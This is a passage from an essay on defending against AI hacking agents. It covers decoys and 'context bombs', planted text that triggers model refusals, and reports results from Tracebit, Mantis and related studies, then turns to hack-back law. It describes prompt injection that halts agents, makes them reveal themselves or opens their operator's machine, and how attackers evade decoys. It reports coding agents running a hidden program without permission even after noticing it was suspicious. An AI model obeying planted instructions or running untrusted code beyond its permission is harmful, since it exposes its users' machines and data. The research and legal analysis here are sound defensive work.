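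A website owner who confuses an unwelcome agent gets the whole benefit, while most of the harm falls on honest users elsewhere, whose assistants become less reliable. The owner therefore has little reason to consider that harm. This is a reason for shared rules, because deceptions that are each reasonable can still be harmful in total.

Developers will also adapt their agents to ignore planted text. When 404 Media gave Elliott's filing to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, the model ruled against Elliott. When asked, it said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. Ignoring planted text protects users from manipulation, but it could also make context bombs and the ICML test less effective. It could even lead an agent to ignore a genuine notice to stop, which would be worse for everyone.

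Widespread deception would also penalise openness. If websites feed false information to agents that identify themselves, an honest operator has good reason to disguise its agent as a human visitor. Website owners would then find it harder to tell honest agents from thieves. A site should therefore openly turn away any identified agent it does not want, and use decoys only on agents that ignore the refusal.

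## What tests of decoys and planted instructions show

If a decoy would stop a theft, the defender doesn't need to break into a stranger's computer to stop it. This argument depends on how well the decoy works. Since late 2024, researchers have let AI agents attack practice systems containing traps, and in most of these tests the agents did far worse than without them. It is less clear how much a trap helps once the defender has fixed the obvious weaknesses.

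### Text that makes an agent refuse

In July 2026, Tracebit tested its context bombs on five models. It built an account on Amazon's cloud service with about 300 resources, made it look like a company's, and left in mistakes that opened ten routes of attack. Tracebit gave each agent a login with few permissions and told it to act as a security tester, explore the whole account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. Some runs used a clean account, and the others added one fake secret containing text meant to trigger the model's safety rules.

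| Share of runs in which the agent... | Clean account | With one context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| gained full administrator access (all five models) | 57% | 5% |
| also planted a lasting way back in (all five models) | 36% | 1% |
| completed at least one attack route (all five models) | 91% | 15% |
| gained full administrator access (Opus 4.8) | 93% | 0% |
| gained full administrator access (GLM 5.2) | 64% | 6% |
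| completed at least one attack route (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90% | 0% |
| completed at least one attack route (DeepSeek 4 Pro) | 100% | 13% |
| completed at least one attack route (Kimi K2.6) | 80% | 22% |

The text has to suit the model. Dangerous biological topics stopped the two Western models, while the three Chinese models, which Tracebit reached through Chinese providers, stopped more often at topics politically sensitive in China. A defender who does not know which model an attacking agent runs on would have to plant both kinds of text. Most of the texts Tracebit tried failed in a realistic attack, because the agent had already read so much else that a short string made little difference. Tracebit kept only those that still worked, so its results show what carefully selected texts can do.

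Tracebit sells decoys, so its comparison deserves a close look. The clean account had no decoy, while the runs with a context bomb had both a fake secret and the triggering text inside it. A fake secret might slow an agent down or make it suspicious whatever it contained. In an earlier study, Tracebit found that agents did less of the worst damage when it warned them they might be facing deception.

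The triggering text probably still caused most of the effect. The comparison runs in Tracebit's second study, in October, included ordinary decoys, and agents achieved at least one of their objectives in 70 of 71 runs. That study used different objectives and partly different models, so it does not settle the question. A third group of runs in the July study, with a plain fake secret, would have settled it with little extra effort.

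The figures for single models are also rough. The July study had 152 runs, or about 15 for each model in each condition. An agent that fails all 15 runs could still have a true success rate of nearly one in five.

The decoy raised an alarm even when the text failed to stop an agent, and no agent completed an attack route without touching the decoy. In Tracebit's earlier study, the best models did something seriously harmful within 14 minutes on average, and ordinary decoys gave defenders about eight minutes' warning. That leaves a person little time to read the alert, work out what is happening and revoke the right password, though they have longer if the agent halts early.

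### Wasting an attacker's time and money

The October study covered 773 runs with seven models, each of which had two hours to work. Tracebit added nine kinds of trap to the ordinary decoys, first separately and then together. Most of the traps used false leads rather than trying to make the model refuse. Tracebit excluded runs in which a model refused or its provider blocked it. With all nine traps in place, the share of runs that achieved an objective fell from 99 per cent to 19 per cent.

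The fake report that passes off real targets as decoys produced much of this effect on its own. Four of the models achieved an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only two of 40 with it. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early, although the real weaknesses were still there.

Other traps only delayed the agents. One gave them encrypted files to crack, which increased GLM 5.3's average time to achieve its first objective from four minutes to 31. GLM 5.3 still succeeded in all ten runs. Such a delay is valuable to a company whose staff are monitoring alerts at the time, but nearly useless otherwise.

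Tracebit reports that six of the models cost 23 times as much to run per objective achieved, $31.10 instead of $1.33. Most of that increase arose because the agents achieved fewer objectives, since the cost of running the models rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times. Thirty dollars would not deter anyone who expected to sell a customer database. Tracebit itself thinks that keeping agents from their objectives matters more than raising the cost, because some attackers have plenty of money and can run many attempts at once.

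The traps worked least well on Astra, an OpenAI model. They lengthened its runs from nine minutes to 81 and cut the number of objectives it achieved by more than half, but it still achieved at least one objective in eight of ten runs. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive. A defender who relies on false leads should therefore expect them to work less well as models improve.

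### Halting an agent or entering its operator's machine

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces the idea of planting text for attacking agents to read to two projects from late 2024. Reworr and Volkov planted text that made the agents reveal themselves. Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, a system whose planted text made agents sabotage their own attack. Mantis can either trap the agent or enter its operator's machine.

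Mantis's developers tested it against three hacking agents that used some of the best models of 2024. The agents attacked three practice machines, chosen because they were very easy to break into. This made the test harder for Mantis, since an agent may find the real weakness before it finds the trap. The agents usually succeeded in at least nine out of ten attempts without Mantis, and in fewer than 3 per cent with it.

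With a fake file server as the decoy, Mantis was slightly more reliable at the harsh defence, getting into the operator's machine, than at the mild one, trapping the agent. It succeeded in 148 of 150 runs with the harsh defence and 143 of 150 with the mild one. The agents broke into the real system in none of the harsh-defence runs and five of the mild-defence runs. The harsh defence was more reliable because the agent only had to make one mistake, whereas the trap had to hold it for the rest of the run.

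In these tests, entering the operator's machine improved protection by about three percentage points. That is a small gain for a defence that could expose everything on someone's computer, though it might matter if the agent threatened a hospital. Pasquini and colleagues also point out that a careful attacker can run the agent on an isolated machine with nothing worth finding. An honest firm may well run its agent on an ordinary office computer, so entering the machine could do more damage to the firm than to a thief.

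Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, tried 15 techniques, 11 of which used plain false information. Some techniques hid valuable files or made up weaknesses for the agent to chase, and others led it to run a program the defender chose. On average, a planted text had its intended effect in 55 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the model. However, false information counted as having its intended effect if the agent merely recorded it as true, which does not always stop an attack.

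Telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions mostly made the techniques less effective, because the models detected the manipulation. One exception was text meant to trigger a model's safety rules. Tracebit likewise found that such orders often strengthened a context bomb, since the defender wants the model to detect a threat and refuse.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then protected 11 practice machines with ten traps each. An agent built on GPT-4o attacked every machine three times with the traps and three times without them. With the traps, it never found a way in, hence the paper's "100% success rate". That figure slightly overstates the traps' effect, because the agent never found a way into three of the machines without the traps either.

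### What a decoy adds to a repaired weakness

These experiments leave the real weakness open and test whether a trap can keep the agent away from it. A company that knows about the weakness could simply fix it instead. Ghifiardi (2026) compared the two approaches in *Optional Traps*. A small model tried to steal records from three versions of a website. The first had a page that exposed a working password. He removed the page in the second, and in the third he kept it but replaced the password with a fake one that raised an alarm.

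The model stole the records in all 20 attempts on the unrepaired version and in none of the 40 attempts on the two repaired versions, one of which also had a fake password. The fake password identified the intruder and cut off its access in 19 of 20 attempts, but it could not prevent any more thefts because the repair alone stopped every attempt. The experiment is therefore good evidence for repairing weaknesses first, but weak evidence that decoys prevent nothing further. A decoy might still help a company with a flaw it has not found.

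In a trial run, a larger model bypassed the decoys that Ghifiardi had placed beside the exposed password. It read the real password and took the records in only six requests. An agent that already has a way in has no reason to explore. Tracebit's agents were told to explore the whole account, which may have made them more likely to reach a trap than a thief's agent with a single target.

### Finding the least costly defence

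One simple way to write the necessity requirement is to give each available defence a weighted cost:

weighted cost = (1 − p) × T + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here *T* is the loss the agent threatens and *p* is the chance that the defence prevents it, so the first term is the loss the defender should still expect. Each *h* is the defence's expected harm to one party, and each *w* is the moral weight of that harm, which is low for a liable person and high for an innocent outsider. The company should choose the defence with the lowest total.

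Suppose the careful firm's agent threatens to cost the company and its customers $200,000†, where the dagger marks an invented number. Losses to the company have a weight of 1†, losses to the firm 0.5† and losses to a bystander 5†. The company can revoke the leaked password, rely on a decoy that halts the agent, or enter the machine the agent is working from, which might belong to a bystander. The 85 per cent success rate for the decoy comes from Tracebit's July study and the 99 per cent for entry from Mantis. Both are probably too high for a real attack.

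| Defence | Chance of working | Cost to the company | Loss to the firm | Expected loss to a bystander | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 95%† | $8,000† | $0† | $0† | $18,000 |
| Halting decoy | 85% | $1,000† | $3,000† | $0† | $32,500 |
| Entering the machine | 99% | $2,000† | $30,000† | $10,000† | $69,000 |

Blocking does the least harm overall, although it burdens the company itself the most. The decoy ranks second because it fails more often, and entering the machine ranks last because it might harm the bystander.

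The ranking would change if hospitals used the same password to order medicines. Revoking it might then cost $60,000† instead of $8,000. That would bring the weighted cost of blocking to $70,000, and the company should rely on the decoy.

If the operator is the thief and the company knows that the machine is his, the bystander's loss disappears. If the thief's loss has a weight of only 0.1†, entering his machine has a weighted cost of $7,000, which makes it the least costly defence on the list, whether or not it is legal. The case against breaking in therefore depends more on who suffers the damage than on how much there is, and Hugging Face's experience shows how hard it is to discover who that would be during an attack.

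The company could also use both the block and the decoy. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.75 per cent, and the combined weighted cost is $12,000. If the decoy catches nothing that the block misses, the combined weighted cost is $20,500, which is higher than the cost of blocking alone. Whether the decoy is necessary depends on how many attacks it stops after a cheaper defence has failed. Neither of Tracebit's studies measured this, and there were no failures to measure after Ghifiardi's repair.

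The formula assumes that small losses to different people can be added up, which many philosophers would dispute when those people are liable, and nobody knows the right weights. It also identifies only the best defence, which may still be disproportionate.

### Honest agents and hijacked defenders

The worked example leaves out other people's agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an honest agent had been given the correct password, but it read the page with the fake one, used that instead and lost its access. This was a single case with a small model, but it counts against treating contact with a decoy as proof of bad intent, since the agent had permission to use the site and no reason to break in.

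If a context bomb halted ten† honest runs a month, each costing its operator $300†, and those losses had a weight of 5†, the decoy's weighted cost would rise from $32,500 to $47,500. A real defender could not fill in these numbers, because neither Tracebit nor Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report how often context bombs stop honest agents. Tracebit argues that an honest agent usually looks up only the secret it needs, while an attacker's agent reads them all. It also suggests that companies choose texts that do not affect the models they use.

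Both suggestions help, but they have gaps. A security firm's agent checking for forgotten passwords has to read every secret, just as a thief's would. A company can choose its own model but not its customers' models, so text that spares the company's agents may halt the customers' agents. Similarly, a false report that convinces an intruder that a real database is a decoy might also convince a new employee. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues require defenders to put misleading text where legitimate users will not rely on it.

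Ghifiardi's own response was mild. The system cut off only the client that had used the fake password, and only for 15 minutes. An honest operator loses little from such a pause, and the defender can extend it if the agent turns out to be hostile. If a pause would protect the records just as well as a halt that destroys a day's work, the necessity requirement favours the pause.

Defenders' own agents are also a danger. In an experiment reported in the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check a software library for security problems. They had hidden a program in the library, along with text that made running it look like part of the check. Both agents ran the program on the user's machine without asking for permission. In some runs, Claude models detected that the program did not match its supposed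 source or did not belong in the library, but ran it anyway.

Milanov and Khlaaf report repeated successes but no success rate, and they did not go beyond running the program. The experiment still shows that a defender's agent can be vulnerable to the same trick as an attacker's. An intruder who expects an agent to read the logs can leave instructions in them.

The AI Now Institute recommends against letting an agent read untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or if people will use its output for security decisions. Taken literally, this would have ruled out Hugging Face's use of models to analyse its logs. A less drastic precaution is to let a model read the logs but not act on them, and to have a person check its conclusions before the company acts on them in ways that could harm outsiders.

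The damage a hijacked defensive agent can do depends on its powers. If it can only revoke passwords, an intruder could use it to lock out honest customers, which is usually reversible. If it can enter other people's machines, the intruder could use it to attack a hospital. A company that gives an agent this power has to include that risk in the expected harm to bystanders, even if it trusts its own judgement about whom to attack. Tracebit's traps do not carry the same risk, because they are fixed in advance and the defender needs no model to read what the intruder writes.

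### How attackers could adapt

The simplest adaptation is to warn the agent. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described their techniques to GPT-4o and told it to avoid them, and the traps' success rate fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent. But the agent also rejected 94 per cent of the harmless material it read, so it would have been almost useless for breaking into anything. A combination of detection methods did better, missing 14 per cent of the traps and rejecting 25 per cent of harmless material. An agent using this combination would still have had a 78 per cent chance of falling for at least one trap if it met ten.

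Warnings helped the attacker much more in a later test. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, told agents how to recognise three widely used decoy programs. The agents then identified 97 per cent of the decoys, compared with 19 per cent without the information, and mistook the real service for a decoy in only 0.7 per cent of cases. The results probably differ because these programs behave in known ways, while the traps in the earlier test were sentences that someone could reword. A company that installs a standard decoy without changing it should assume that a well-prepared agent will recognise it. Cordeiro and colleagues also disabled one of the decoys and falsified what another reported, so an unmaintained decoy can become a weakness.

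*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. The paper's own defence works without fooling the agent with a message. Once the system has identified a visitor as an attacker with enough confidence, it sends everything the visitor does to an isolated copy of the website, where a working attack harms nothing. The copy has much the same effect on the agent's operator as a decoy, without affecting the operator's machine.

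An attacker might get around context bombs by switching to a model without safety rules, and Tracebit has not tested such models. Schneier expects more attackers to make this switch as they run models on their own computers. An attacker could also filter out the triggering text before the model reads it. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions in general.

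This could change whom a context bomb affects. Thieves have a strong reason to switch to models without safety rules, while the careful firm and the user of a hijacked agent will probably keep using mainstream products. If so, the agents that a context bomb still stops will increasingly belong to people who meant no harm. That would not make the defence wrong, since a hijacked agent can steal as much as a thief's own agent. But a company could no longer assume that most of the operators it affects are liable, and it would have more reason to prefer a short pause and to compensate people for lost work.

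None of these results shows how often planted text would stop a real thief. The agents worked in practice accounts, and Tracebit's agents had been told they were security testers. Ghifiardi writes that Reworr and Volkov put their trap on the open internet, but to detect AI agents rather than to measure how many attacks it prevented.

Most of the tests also end a run when the agent gives up, but a thief can start another. Kimi K2.6 completed an attack route in 22 per cent of runs despite the context bomb. If attempts were independent, five would give it a 71 per cent chance of completing at least one. But the first attempt would normally set off the alarm, and if someone then revoked the stolen login, the other four would need a new way in.

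## Whether victims should be allowed to hack back themselves

A decoy doesn't help once the customer records are on the operator's machine. Breaking in to recover them is very probably a crime in the United States, whoever the operator is. In 2017 and 2019, members of Congress proposed a bill that would have allowed some break-ins of this kind. Most of the arguments about that bill still apply, though they are older than today's AI agents.

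### What the law forbids

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Two of its offences matter most here. One is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The other is knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so deleting files and locking the owner out both count. The Act applies to nearly every computer on the internet, including many in other countries.

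Unauthorised access can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the hacker acted for commercial advantage. Intentional damage can bring up to ten years if it causes losses of at least $5,000. The victim of a violation may also sue, but usually only if the losses reach $5,000 within a year.

The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for victims. Congress may never have considered one. In *The Hackback Debate* (2012), a collection of exchanges between the lawyers Stewart Baker, Orin Kerr and Eugene Volokh, Kerr writes that he knows of no evidence that anyone in Congress had heard of hacking back when it passed the Act in 1986.

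Because the offences require intent, a defender can fare worse under the Act than the operator of a harmful agent. The careless firm never meant its agent to enter the company's servers, and lawyers at two law firms consider it an open question whether a business in that position has broken the Act (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*; Alston & Bird, 2026). If the company then broke into the firm's machine on purpose, it would have the required intent and might be the only one of the two to have committed a crime.

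The company has much more freedom on its own network. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was up for renewal in 2026, lets organisations monitor their own systems and run defences on them. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that defences inside the network are generally lawful and that the legal risk begins outside it. It adds that a company is also responsible for its own defensive agents. If such an agent follows an attacker onto a third party's server, the company cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously.

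British law is broadly similar. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to programs or data, and it has no exception for victims either. Under the British Act, however, authorisation comes from whoever is entitled to control access to the particular program or data. A company might argue that it is still entitled to control access to its own stolen records, but this would not cover anything else it had to open to reach them. *Ethics of Hacking Back* (Lin, 2016) points out that hacking back can also break foreign law, so an American company that attacks a server in Britain has to consider both countries' laws.

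### Whether courts could excuse a victim anyway

Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency, thinks American law can already be read to allow hacking back. The Act never defines "authorization", and Baker argues that victims have a right to follow their stolen data wherever the thief takes it. He adds that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

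Kerr, a law professor who used to prosecute computer crimes, thinks Baker's reading of the Act is obviously wrong. He argues that the Act is a trespass law, so the owner of a computer decides who may enter it, just as you may not break into your neighbour's house to get back your baseball glove. He also worries that Baker's reading would let music companies search the computers of anyone they suspected of piracy. Baker replies that courts could demand strong evidence and refuse to treat the piracy of a 99-cent song like a campaign of espionage.

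Kerr has the better reading of the Act. Baker's best textual argument is that the Act describes people who exceed their authorised access as obtaining information they are not "entitled" to obtain, which suggests that authorisation depends on a person's rights more generally. But that definition concerns people who already have permission to use the computer, and a company breaking into the thief's server has no such permission.

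Kerr suggests that Baker should appeal to necessity instead and argue that the break-in was unauthorised but justified. This is close to a lesser-evil justification. However, it is uncertain whether federal criminal law recognises a necessity defence.

Eugene Volokh, another law professor, points out that the federal assault law doesn't mention self-defence either, yet courts allow it. He thinks the same should hold for defence of property, which the common law has long accepted. Kerr answers that the Supreme Court, in *Dixon v. United States* (2006), told judges to ask what Congress would have wanted for the particular offence. Kerr found only about 30 federal cases that discussed defence of property, almost all about physical assaults. Volokh replies that prosecutors rarely charge people who use mild force to protect something like a briefcase.

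Even if Volokh is right, the defence might cover only some targets. The treatise he quotes describes conduct "harmful to the aggressor" that is necessary and reasonable in relation to the threat. That fits an attack on the thief's own server much better than an attack on a hospital's server that the thief is using. Volokh asks whether it should matter that the owner of a hijacked computer was negligent, and whether disabling a hospital's machine would count as lethal force.

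Neither man could cite a case on hacking back, and Lin still knew of none in 2016. One of his explanations is that prosecutors would need the original hacker to come forward as a victim. A thief is unlikely to do that, but an honest firm whose agent had gone astray would have no reason to hide, so hacking back against an agent could produce a test case.

### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

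The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (U.S. Congress, 2019) was the second version of a bill by Tom Graves, a Republican from Georgia. It would have given victims a defence against criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Graves said that "technology has outpaced public policy" (The Washington Times, 2019).

Under the bill, any person or organisation suffering a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" could hack back or direct someone else to. The bill's preamble says that only "qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution" should use these methods, but its rules require no qualifications and set no standard of proof. They also do not define "persistent", so an agent that copied everything in one night might not have counted as a persistent intrusion.

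A defender could enter the attacker's computer to gather information in order to identify the attacker for the authorities, disrupt the continuing attack on the defender's own network, or study the attacker's methods. The defender could not destroy other people's data, recklessly cause injury or serious financial loss, endanger public health or safety, or affect certain government computers. Since the ban on destruction covered only information that "does not belong to the victim", a defender could apparently have deleted its own stolen records.

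**Notice to the FBI.** Before acting, the defender had to tell an FBI task force what had happened, whom it meant to target, and how it would preserve evidence and avoid damaging other people's machines. It then had to wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice, but it did not need approval. A two-year pilot would have let defenders ask for a review. Even the short wait for acknowledgement might be too long against an agent as fast as those in Tracebit's tests.

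The bill protected computers that an attacker uses but does not own or mainly control. On such a machine, a defender could only do the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack, and could not intentionally gain "intrusive or remote access". The bill did not explain how to do useful reconnaissance without such access. It was also unclear about honest mistakes. A defender who mistook Modal's customer for the attacker and gained access would have entered an intermediary's machine without intending to.

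The bill defined an attacker as the person or entity that is "the source" of the intrusion, whether or not they are to blame. This resembles Thomson's causal account of liability more than its rivals. The company could have entered the careful firm's server on the same terms as the thief's. Ferzan would reject this, and McMahan would accept it only if the company took more care to limit the harm to the firm. The bill would have protected the hijacked user better, because if the outsider is the source of the attack, the user's laptop is an intermediary machine and the company would have had to stay out of it.

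### Civil suits as compensation

Under the bill, an American person or organisation targeted by a defender could still sue for damages. A defender might escape prison but still owe damages. This suits lesser-evil cases. For instance, if Hugging Face had disabled the Modal customer's machine, the customer could have sued for its losses.

The bill left large gaps in compensation, though. It mentioned only American targets, so a Canadian hospital's position was unclear. The word "targeted" might have excluded the two hundred shops on the thief's shared server. The $5,000 threshold would usually have prevented the hijacked user from suing over a $40 late fee. The defender had to notify the FBI but not the machine's owner, who might never have learned whom to sue.

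The bill also did not limit lawsuits to innocent people. A thief is unlikely to sue, but the careless firm might, even though it is liable on most accounts. The bill would have helped innocent people more by requiring defenders to carry insurance and to tell affected owners what they had done.

### Why the bill failed

Neither version got past a House subcommittee. LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017) lists the first as having died in committee, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the second as dead after its referral in June 2019. Committees often let bills die without explaining why. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019) predicted the second bill's failure, arguing that none of its supporters sat on the Judiciary Committee. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one cosponsor, Guy Reschenthaler, was a member.

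The Justice Department had also long opposed hacking back, and the bill left much of the oversight unplanned. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who has done much to develop the moral case for hacking back, thought it "much too premature to allow for hacking back, even if the practice isn't immoral" (Stanford CIS's *When Companies Get Hacked, Should They Be Allowed to Hack Back?*). He wanted a process for approving or reviewing counter-attacks and penalties for irresponsible ones.

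### The case for letting victims act

Supporters of hacking back first point to weak law enforcement. According to the bill, the Justice Department prosecuted only 165 cases of computer fraud in 2017. Baker doubts that the government has enough skilled people to wait inside large companies' networks until an attacker appears, and notes that neither the companies nor privacy campaigners would want them there. He suggests that companies could instead hire their own investigators, under government rules. He does not defend destroying attackers' machines, which he thinks are far more useful as sources of information.

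Lin also argues from self-defence. He says people gave up most of their right to use force in return for the state's protection, so if the state cannot protect them from a threat, part of that right may return to them. In Lin and Roff's *Should Washington Allow Companies to Strike Back Against Hackers?*, he concludes that companies may be morally justified in striking back even if it is illegal. Heather Roff, a scholar of international studies, argues the opposite side.

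Lin's argument is persuasive against the thief, but it explains only why the company may do what the police would otherwise do. It does not make anyone liable who was not liable before. The police may not wreck a hospital's server to protect commercial records, so the argument does not permit the company to do so.

Supporters also argue that hacking back would deter attacks. A criminal who risks losing his own files may look for an easier victim, though Lin accepts that this would not discourage attackers with ideological motives. Deterrence also needs its own moral justification, because a thief may be liable to harm that stops his attack but not to harm that frightens other thieves. The threat of retaliation cannot deter careless operators from attacks they never planned, but it might lead them to supervise their agents better. The prospect of paying damages would give them the same incentive,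 and a court could check that it had the right firm before awarding any.

### Arguments that the target is not liable

The most common objection is that the defender will hit the wrong person. Kerr explains that this happens easily because an attacker at computer A can go through B and C to reach D, and the defender at D then sees an attack from C. Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, makes the same point about hijacked machines, whose owners may be victims too. On both arguments, the attacker is liable, but the machine the defender enters belongs to someone else.

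*The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons* treats even tracing an attack as morally suspect when it involves trespassing on innocent people's computers. Baker thinks the trespass does little harm, because the owner has already lost control of the computer and its privacy. The information on it might also identify hundreds of other victims.

The first of these reasons is weak, because a burglary does not entitle the neighbours to search the house. The second is a good lesser-evil argument, but it supports little more than copying the attacker's logs. Baker himself says that "all bets are off" if the defender damages an innocent person's machine.

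Baker also asks why the law should presume that an unknown machine belongs to an innocent person, since this protects attackers. He cites evidence that some hackers were starting to use their own machines. But the intrusion at Hugging Face ran through strangers' accounts, which supports the presumption. Presuming innocence lets some thieves get away from the company, but innocent people would lose their data if the law presumed the opposite.

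Another reply, from Lin, is that attribution may not always matter. Police may shoot someone whom criminals have forced to carry a bomb, without first finding out whether he is to blame. But this example shows only that people may sometimes harm an innocent threat to save lives. It gives much less support for hacking back to protect a company's records, especially if the attack has already ended.

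### Arguments that hacking back is unnecessary

Even if the company were certain it had found the thief, breaking into his server might not protect the records. Lin asks how anyone could steal back a secret. The thief may have another copy, so the company still has to treat the data as compromised after deleting the records from his server. A break-in that is unlikely to prevent publication is hard to call necessary. Breaking in is easier to justify while the agent is still sending records to a single known machine.

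Companies can also ask a court for help. Aspen Digital describes how Microsoft obtained an emergency order in 2020 to disable the servers controlling Trickbot, a large network of infected computers. In 2025, another order allowed Microsoft to seize 338 websites linked to a service that stole passwords. Getting a court order is less objectionable than a private break-in because a judge examines the evidence first, but it is less useful against an agent that finishes its work in minutes.

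Striking back may make the attack worse. Raghavan and colleagues describe an operation against the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon, which responded by attacking the FBI and its partners. The hackers gave up when they realised they were fighting the FBI, but a private company would not have that protection.

### A moral permission the law might still refuse

If the company has found the thief, has no milder defence and will harm nobody else, it has a strong moral case for entering his server. That doesn't mean the law should let companies do this, because the law also has to govern companies that only think they are in this position.

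Kerr describes how criminals could exploit a legal right to hack back. In what he calls a bankshot attack, someone who wants to harm a business sends attacks through its computers and waits for the victims to retaliate against it. He also imagines someone faking an attack by one company on another, so that the two keep attacking each other, each believing it is defending itself. Two companies with automated defences could exchange many attacks before anyone noticed.

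Hacking back might also cause escalation between countries, because a foreign government could mistake a company's counter-attack for an act of the American state. Lin replied in 2016 that two decades of cyberattacks had led to little escalation, and that when a mugging victim fights back, we do not blame the victim for what the mugger does next. His reply is fair to the victim, but lawmakers also have to consider the people who would suffer from the retaliation and who have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm.

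Schneier objects to hacking back on due process grounds, calling it an "incredibly dumb idea" that punishes people before anyone has found them guilty. He was responding in April 2026 to a new American strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. He also rejected any return to letters of marque, which once licensed private ships to attack enemies. According to Raghavan and colleagues, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that the administration is not asking companies to conduct offensive operations. The August 2026 memorandum on operations under government direction came later.

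Schneier is right that punishment requires a trial, but self-defence normally doesn't. Volokh notes that American law has always let people use some force to protect their property without treating them as vigilantes. The due-process objection is therefore much stronger against wiping a server the day after an attack than against stopping a theft in progress.

Kerr's argument about incentives is harder to answer, because it would hold even if most defenders were honest and careful. It is a good reason not to give companies a general right to hack back in advance, but a weaker reason not to excuse a defender afterwards if she can prove that she hit the right machine and had no alternative. Few companies would risk relying on a defence they had to prove in court, so criminals would have less to exploit. Lin suggests a similar review after the event when there is no time to seek a warrant. In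 Stanford CIS's *Hitting back at hackers*, he describes a moral case for hacking back but "an under-developed case for its legality ...".

### Whether planted text counts as hacking

A planted instruction does not fit easily into this debate. Suppose the thief's agent opens a file on the company's server, reads a context bomb and halts. The company has sent nothing to the thief's machine, but its text has stopped a program there. No court appears to have ruled on a defender who did this, and most lawyers who discuss planted text are concerned with text planted by attackers.

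The closest guidance on the offence of unauthorised access is the ruling in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges took "access" to mean "entering a computer system itself". Perplexity sent instructions to a customer's browser, which probably did not count as access. By analogy, a company that leaves text on its own server does not enter the machine of an operator whose agent fetches that text.

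The analogy is imperfect because Perplexity's customers had chosen to let it direct their browsers, whereas no operator agrees to follow a defender's hidden orders. The ruling was also preliminary, and the judges said that an agent with more autonomy might lead to a different result. Shumaker, a law firm, thinks the judges' description of the agent as a tool matters well beyond this case. That description could help either side here, since it implies that the operator fetched the text himself, but also that a company that takes control of the agent is using his tool without permission.

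Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the Act does not cover planted text. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether a person had passed a closed "gate" on a computer. Someone who plants text in their own content passes no gate, and the agent that reads it has permission to access whatever it reaches on its operator's machine. Khanna thinks Congress should fix this flaw because it also protects criminals who plant instructions.

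The law professor Ido Kilovaty takes the opposite view of some manipulation. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), he argues that tricking a model into ignoring its built-in restrictions is like bypassing a login screen, and so counts as unauthorised access. He is writing about people who type such tricks into someone else's AI system. His argument hardly applies to a context bomb, which works by triggering the model's restrictions rather than bypassing them. It applies better to text that makes an agent ignore its operator and hand over the operator's files.

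The offence of causing damage may be a greater risk for defenders, because it does not require access. Khanna thinks it is unsettled whether ordinary language counts as a "program, information, code, or command". The word "information" seems broad enough to cover it, but it is less clear that the defender causes a transmission when the agent itself fetches the text. Aspen Digital suggests that a defender who booby-traps a file could similarly argue that the thief moved it to his own computer and that the defender sent it no commands afterwards.

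Halting a run might also not count as damage, since the operator can usually restart the agent and nothing on his machine has changed. But the Act counts impairment to the "availability" of a program as damage, and a court could decide that an agent which keeps stopping is unavailable. The text may also affect a second computer, since many operators rent a model that runs on the developer's machines.

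The legal risk rises when the text makes the agent send something back. Raghavan and colleagues think that a hidden marker in a file may lawfully report an intruder's address from inside the company's network, but that it might violate the Act if it kept reporting from the thief's computer. An instruction telling the agent to reveal its operator's plans might violate the Act for the same reason, and could also breach trade-secret law. Kilpatrick, another law firm, says that no court has settled how trade-secret law treats planted instructions, but that they would probably count as an improper way to obtain a secret.

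The failed bill would have settled part of this by exempting code that an intruder takes from the defender's computer, provided that the code only helps to identify the intruder and does not destroy data, disable the intruder's machine or open a way into it. Text that made an agent report its location might have qualified, but a context bomb would not have, because its purpose is to stop the agent.

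A defender who uses planted text to open a connection into the operator's machine, as Mantis can, is unlikely to succeed with any of these arguments. She enters that machine once she starts giving commands on it. She could argue that the operator's own agent let her in, but Raghavan and colleagues warn that permission obtained by deception may not count as authorisation.

British law may allow defenders to do less. One offence covers causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access, so it matters less who entered which machine. Text that made an agent open its operator's private files would fit that description quite well. Another offence covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program's operation, which might even include a context bomb.

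## Striking back under government direction

Kerr's worry about false trails applies to every company that picks its own target. One response is to let private firms strike back only on the government's behalf, with officials deciding whom they may hack and supervising what they do. The United States adopted a version of this approach in August 2026, after two bills in Congress proposed giving private hackers more freedom.

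### From letters of marque to government contracts

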